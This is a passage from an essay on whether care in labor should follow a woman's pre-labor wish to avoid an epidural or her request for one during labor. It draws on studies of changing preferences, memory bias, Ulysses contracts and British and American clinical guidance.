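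No one could ethically assign women to more or less labor pain, but in active labor the pain rises and falls every few minutes with the contractions, while the time until the birth hardly changes. A researcher could ask women whether they want anesthesia during a contraction and again in the pause after it. Their preference for it should weaken in the pauses if it depends on pain, and stay about the same if it depends on nearness. To vary nearness while holding pain constant, the researcher could compare women who report equally severe pain, some of whom can have an epidural immediately and some of whom must wait an hour for the anesthetist. Discounting predicts that more of the first group will want one.

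## Which preference should guide care

Christensen-Szalanski studied childbirth to find out when doctors should measure a patient's values. The timing matters in decision analysis, in which a doctor weights each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much the patient values it. If the patient's stated values change, the option that scores highest may change too.

Christensen-Szalanski concluded that values measured at the wrong time may not represent a patient's long-term preference, and that a decision based on them may follow an impulse. He also concluded that people are less reliable judges of outcomes they have never experienced. When a patient's current and long-term values differ, it is hard to say who is being rational. If a woman in labor asks for an epidural and her midwife reminds her of her plan to avoid one, both are acting sensibly, because the woman is following her current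 values and the midwife is following the ones she held before labor.

For a first-time mother these conclusions conflict. The risk that she will choose on impulse during labor is a reason to ask her beforehand, but at that point she has never felt labor pain. A month after the birth she is calm and has that experience, but her answer can only guide care for a later birth.

### The case for the earlier preference

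The study lends itself to an argument for following what a woman said in pregnancy:

1. Before labor and a month after the birth, women prefer to avoid anesthesia. They prefer to avoid pain only during labor.
2. Care should serve what will satisfy a patient in the long run.
3. The preference in labor is therefore an exception, and should give way to the lasting one.

Labor is over in a day or two, but a woman may think about the birth for the rest of her life. *Changing Birth Preferences* (Carlton and Callister, 2005) notes that women still remember giving birth vividly decades later. If a woman regrets having had an epidural, the regret could last much longer than the pain would have.

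### Whether the calm answers are better informed

Women may give the same answer before and after labor because they underrate the pain when they are not feeling it. The hot-cold empathy gap would predict this, and if that explanation is right, the agreement is not evidence that either answer is correct.

Harding, George and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence on this in *Patient Preferences for Outcomes Associated With Labor Epidural Analgesia*. At a hospital in Halifax, Canada, they questioned 105 pregnant women who were open to having an epidural and 115 other women who had given birth with one the day before. The pregnant women did not underestimate the pain before an epidural. Their median forecast was 10 out of 10, and the new mothers' median rating was 9.

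The new mothers valued pain relief more than the pregnant women did. Each woman divided an imaginary $100 among ten outcomes, such as a short labor or freedom from nausea. The pregnant women put a median of $30 on getting the pain relief they wanted, and the new mothers put $50 on it. The empathy gap would produce this pattern. But the two groups were made up of different women, and the new mothers had all chosen an epidural, so they may have cared more about relief from the start.

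Memory is also biased. *In Pain Thou Shalt Bring Forth Children* (2014) compared the pain women felt during labor with the pain they remembered two days and two months later. The remembered pain tended toward the average of the worst pain and the pain at the end, and the length of labor made little difference to it.

Suppose a woman's pain peaks at 9 out of 10. If it is still 9 at the end of labor, the average of the peak and the end is 9. If an epidural brings it down to 3 by the end, the average is 6, whether labor lasted six hours or twenty. The study's comparison of mothers who did and did not have an epidural at the end fits this pattern. A woman who had an epidural may therefore remember labor as fairly bearable because of it, and conclude that she could have managed without it. This could have happened to some of the women Christensen-Szalanski studied, if they received anesthesia.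 The bias was weaker at two months in women who had given birth before.

Going through labor can also make women care more about severe pain. *Prospective longitudinal cohort questionnaire assessment of labouring women's preference* (2014) reports on 40 healthy women who were about to have labor induced. Before active labor, and again within 24 hours of delivery, they answered seven hypothetical questions about whether they would prefer milder pain for longer or stronger pain for less time. Intensity multiplied by time was the same for both options, as it would be for a pain of 3 lasting eight hours and a pain of 6 lasting four.

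The women preferred the milder, longer pain both times, and more strongly after delivery (p = 0.03). If they had learned from labor that intense pain was tolerable as long as it ended soon, the preference should have weakened. However, they answered within a day of the birth, not a month later, and nobody asked them to weigh pain against anesthesia. Memory may also partly explain the shift, since a woman who barely remembers how long labor lasted will tend to think that extra hours of mild pain matter little.

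### Whose satisfaction counts

The premise that care should serve lasting satisfaction overlooks the woman in labor, who bears the pain and is asking for relief. She was not in that pain when she ruled out an epidural during pregnancy. If a drug could erase all memory of an operation performed without anesthetic, few people would conclude that the patient's pain had not mattered. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG, 2019) points out that people do not find it acceptable in any other situation to leave a patient in severe pain that a doctor could safely treat.

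Even if only a woman's lasting satisfaction mattered, that might not favor following her earlier preference. *FIGO statement on respectful care* (Miranda, Bareghamyan et al., 2025), from the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics, reports that women consider personal achievement and control essential to a good experience of birth. Keeping to her plan may give a woman a sense of achievement, but she has more control if she can change it. A midwife who withholds an epidural to protect a woman's later satisfaction could therefore easily reduce it.

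Carlton and Callister interviewed 20 women in the western United States who had stated a birth preference on admission and later changed it. They had seen in their clinical work that such a change may leave a woman feeling guilty or inadequate. Since all 20 women had changed their preference, the interviews cannot show whether they felt worse than women who kept to their plans, or than women who wanted relief and did not get it. The second comparison matters most for the argument, because a policy of enforcing the earlier preference would leave some women without relief they wanted.

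### Whether the request is an impulse

The women Carlton and Callister interviewed gave several reasons for changing their preference, including intense pain, exhaustion, the length of labor and not having known what to expect. Some of these are new information, which is a good reason for a woman to reconsider, regardless of how she discounts the future.

During labor, she can also weigh the drawbacks of an epidural. NICE's *Intrapartum care*, the national guideline for labor care in England, tells staff to explain that an epidural is associated with a longer pushing stage and a greater chance of a birth with forceps or a suction cup. It may also make moving around harder, but it is not associated with a longer first stage of labor or more unplanned cesareans. If a woman planned to avoid an epidural mainly because she feared it would lead to a cesarean, her request for one during labor may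 be better informed than her plan.

The argument for following the earlier preference would also support treating some women against their will. A woman might plan for months to have an epidural, refuse it in labor because the needle frightens her, and a month later wish she had accepted. Her preferences before and after labor agree, so the argument would favor inserting the needle despite her refusal. Hardly anyone would accept that. A defender could answer that forcing a treatment on someone is worse than withholding one, which is true, but then lasting preferences no longer decide the matter.

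### How many women change their plans

In some hospitals, most women who do not plan to have an epidural get one. *Patient Decision Making Surrounding Epidural Use in Labor* followed 199 first-time mothers at Loyola University Medical Center, near Chicago, who stated their plans after admission.

| Plan on admission | Women | Received an epidural |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural | 144 | 141 (98%) |
| No epidural planned | 55 | 49 (89%) |

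So nearly all the departures from plan were in the direction that Christensen-Szalanski found. But not planning an epidural is weaker than wanting to avoid one, and some of the 55 may have been undecided. The women who departed from their plans said they had wanted to be more comfortable and thought an epidural would make labor more enjoyable. The study also included women with induced labor and took place in a hospital where epidurals were readily available.

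Where women plan to give birth seems to make a large difference. NICE reports, from studies in England and Norway, that 349 of every 1,000 low-risk first-time mothers who planned to give birth in an obstetric unit had an epidural or a spinal injection, compared with 218 of every 1,000 who planned a home birth. Women who choose to give birth at home are probably keener to avoid drugs, so the setting does not explain the whole difference. But a woman at home who wants an epidural has to travel to an obstetric unit first, and some may decide against it for that reason.

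### Instructions meant to bind

A woman who wants to commit herself in advance is like Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and to ignore any order to untie him. *The Ulysses contract in obstetrics* describes birth plans, in which women set out their wishes for labor, as a possible contract of this kind. It argues that staff should respect the plan, but that a woman's clear choice during labor should override it, even though labor may reduce her ability to decide and communicate.

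This makes the plan binding only when she is not expressing a clear choice. English law has a similar rule. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult can refuse a treatment in advance, but the refusal takes effect only if they lose capacity, the ability to make the decision. *Consent for anaesthesia 2017* (Yentis, Hartle and colleagues, 2017), a set of guidelines for anesthetists in Britain and Ireland, applies this to labor. If a woman loses capacity, staff should treat her birth plan as an advance decision and respect any refusal in it. If she still has capacity and asks for an epidural, they must respect her request, regardless of the plan.

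A Ulysses contract is therefore of little use to a woman who wants to guard against her own request for an epidural, because she wants it to apply while she is awake, in pain and able to ask, which is when she can legally revoke it. A planned home birth comes closer to binding her, because she would have to travel to get the epidural. But it can't bind her completely. NICE treats a transfer for pain relief as urgent, and 450 of every 1,000 low-risk first-time mothers who planned a home birth transferred to an obstetric unit, for all reasons combined.

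Binding instructions are also risky because a woman cannot foresee everything that may happen. In *Ethics round table* (Wilkinson, Teli and colleagues, 2025), two obstetricians discuss an imaginary patient who wants a home birth and refuses forceps or a cesarean under any circumstances. They would support her at home if she insisted, but would revisit her refusal with her in an emergency. The stakes are usually lower with an epidural, but the reason for asking again is much the same, since the woman decided before she knew how labor would go.

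### Honoring the request made in labor

Katie Ben, an anesthetist in New Zealand, defends the opposite position in *Isn’t it a woman’s prerogative to change her mind?* (2019). She considers a patient who declined an epidural and later asked for one. Ben argues that the patient made two autonomous decisions, and that staff respected each one when she made it. On this view, the refusal governed the patient's care until she withdrew it, and nobody has to decide which preference is the real one.

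Yentis and colleagues say that pain, fatigue and drugs can impair a woman's capacity to consent during labor, but remove it only when the impairment is severe. The legal test is whether she can understand the relevant information, retain it, use and weigh it, and communicate a decision. She does not have to weigh it as she would have before labor. So even if Loewenstein is right that pain changes how much she wants relief, that change alone does not make her incapable of choosing it.

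Professional guidance largely supports following the preference a woman expresses during labor. NICE tells staff to make sure a woman knows that she can change her mind, and to support her if she chooses an epidural after discussing the benefits and risks. Miranda and colleagues state that being in labor does not stop a woman from making decisions, and that she should have the final say if she has capacity. ACOG considers a woman's request a sufficient medical reason for pain relief unless there is a medical reason against it.

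Consent can be poor, however. In *Obstetric violence*, an interview study, a mother describes signing the epidural form while in pain and in an awkward position. "You sign whatever they put in front of you," she says. She may have had the capacity to consent and a settled wish for pain relief, but she had not read about the risks.

### Stating a preference and deciding later

Lally (2011), in *Decision making in pregnancy and childbirth*, proposes a way around this problem. She interviewed women during pregnancy and after birth, and held focus groups with midwives, obstetricians and anesthetists. Labor often differed from what the women had expected, both in how long it lasted and how much it hurt. Staff did not routinely ask them at any point in pregnancy what mattered to them about pain relief.

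Lally suggests that a woman should learn about the options in pregnancy, work out what she values and state a preference, but decide only in labor, when she knows how much pain she is in. Many women seem to want this. Jodzis, Walędziak and colleagues (2022), in *Intrapartum Analgesia*, cite a Swedish study of 239 pregnant women. In it, 69 percent of first-time mothers and 39 percent of experienced ones wanted to decide on pain relief in the moment, after talking to the midwife. In their own surveys of Polish women, about 40 percent in both 2010 and 2020 thought the patient should choose when to have pain relief, though few of those women were pregnant.

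The proposal depends on women getting the information early. The RCoA, the British college of anesthetists, recommends that every maternity unit provide information about epidurals in early pregnancy. The GMC, which regulates British doctors, recommends in *Looking ahead to future decisions* that treatments that may come up in labor be discussed beforehand, so that a woman who has to decide quickly has already had time to think. *Consent for anaesthesia*, by McLeod, Bogod and colleagues, replaced the 2017 guidelines for anesthetists in July 2026 and updated the advice on when and how to discuss consent.

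Under Lally's plan, a woman still decides during labor, when she is most likely to act on impulse if Christensen-Szalanski is right. But a midwife who knows why the woman wanted to avoid anesthesia can tell her whether the reason still applies. If she wanted to be awake for the birth, an epidural will not prevent that. If she wanted to stay on her feet, she may still be able to walk with help if she has enough strength and feeling in her legs. If she wanted to give birth without drugs, an epidural would rule that out, and the midwife can ask whether she would like to try something else first.
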